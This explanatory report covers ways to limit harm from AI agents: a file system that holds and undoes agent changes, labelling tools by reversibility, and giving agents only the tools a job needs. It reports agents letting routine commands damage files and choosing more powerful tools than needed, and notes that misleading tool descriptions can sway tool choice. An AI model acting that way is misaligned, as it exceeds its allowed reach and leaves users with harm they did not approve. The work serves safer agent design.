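Making actions reversible reduces an agent's capability less than limiting its actions does, because the agent can still do everything. YoloFS, a file system built by the team that studied the 290 reports, holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent sees which files changed and can undo the changes. In a test on 11 tasks where a routine command also damaged files, Claude Code without YoloFS let the damage happen in ten and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the task, so the user would have had to catch it in the final review.

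On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS also cut permission requests from an average of 0.9 to 0.4 per task, with about the same success rate. A program answered the requests, so the test doesn't show how carefully people would review the changes. Agents may also need the list of changed files to correct themselves. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) found that agents operating computers had neither the tendency nor the ability to recover from their mistakes unaided.

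Undo cannot always restore the earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi argue that exact recovery is possible only if there is a full record of that state, it can be restored without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An email sent to the wrong person fails the last condition even if the sender can delete it. Restoring an old copy of a file can also erase someone else's later work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, software that merged the two versions kept a colleague's later changes when they were in a separate paragraph, but left overlapping changes for a person to resolve.

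They also labelled 536 tools by how far someone could undo their effects. Of the 203 that did more than read, they classed 115 (57 per cent) as irreversible. They made these draft labels with AI help. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 tools, again with AI help, the new ratings matched the draft for only 75 and were mostly more cautious for the rest. An "undo" badge would so need careful checking before anyone relied on it. Labelling every tool by hand would also be a huge job, since Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026.

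Giving an agent only the tools for the current job can produce a much tighter limit. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of summarising the open issues in one software project, which takes only two tools, both read-only. Leaving out stronger tools matters because agents often use them unnecessarily. The same paper cites a test of 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed over 30 per cent of the time. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) studied this behaviour in simulations and also looked at agents that switch to a stronger tool after a temporary failure. In that study, further training reduced the unnecessary use of stronger tools.

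A person or a model still has to choose the tools. In Rai's test, the model that chose them offered an average of 2.6 out of 42 and left out a needed tool in only three of 119 tasks. But the version that combined the chosen tools with code could search the full list if it got stuck, so the selection didn't strictly limit it. Rai also found that a misleading tool description could influence which tools a general language model chose. Ordinary requests can also be vague. For example, "Sort out my trip" might mean reading a few emails or rebooking a flight.

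Choosing tools for each job would also make the agent less uniform, so what users had learned about its limits would soon be out of date. One compromise, so far untested, would be to offer a few fixed sets of tools with plain names, such as "calendar only" or "read my email". Each set would fit some jobs less closely than a custom selection, but users would see the same sets every week and could learn what each allows.
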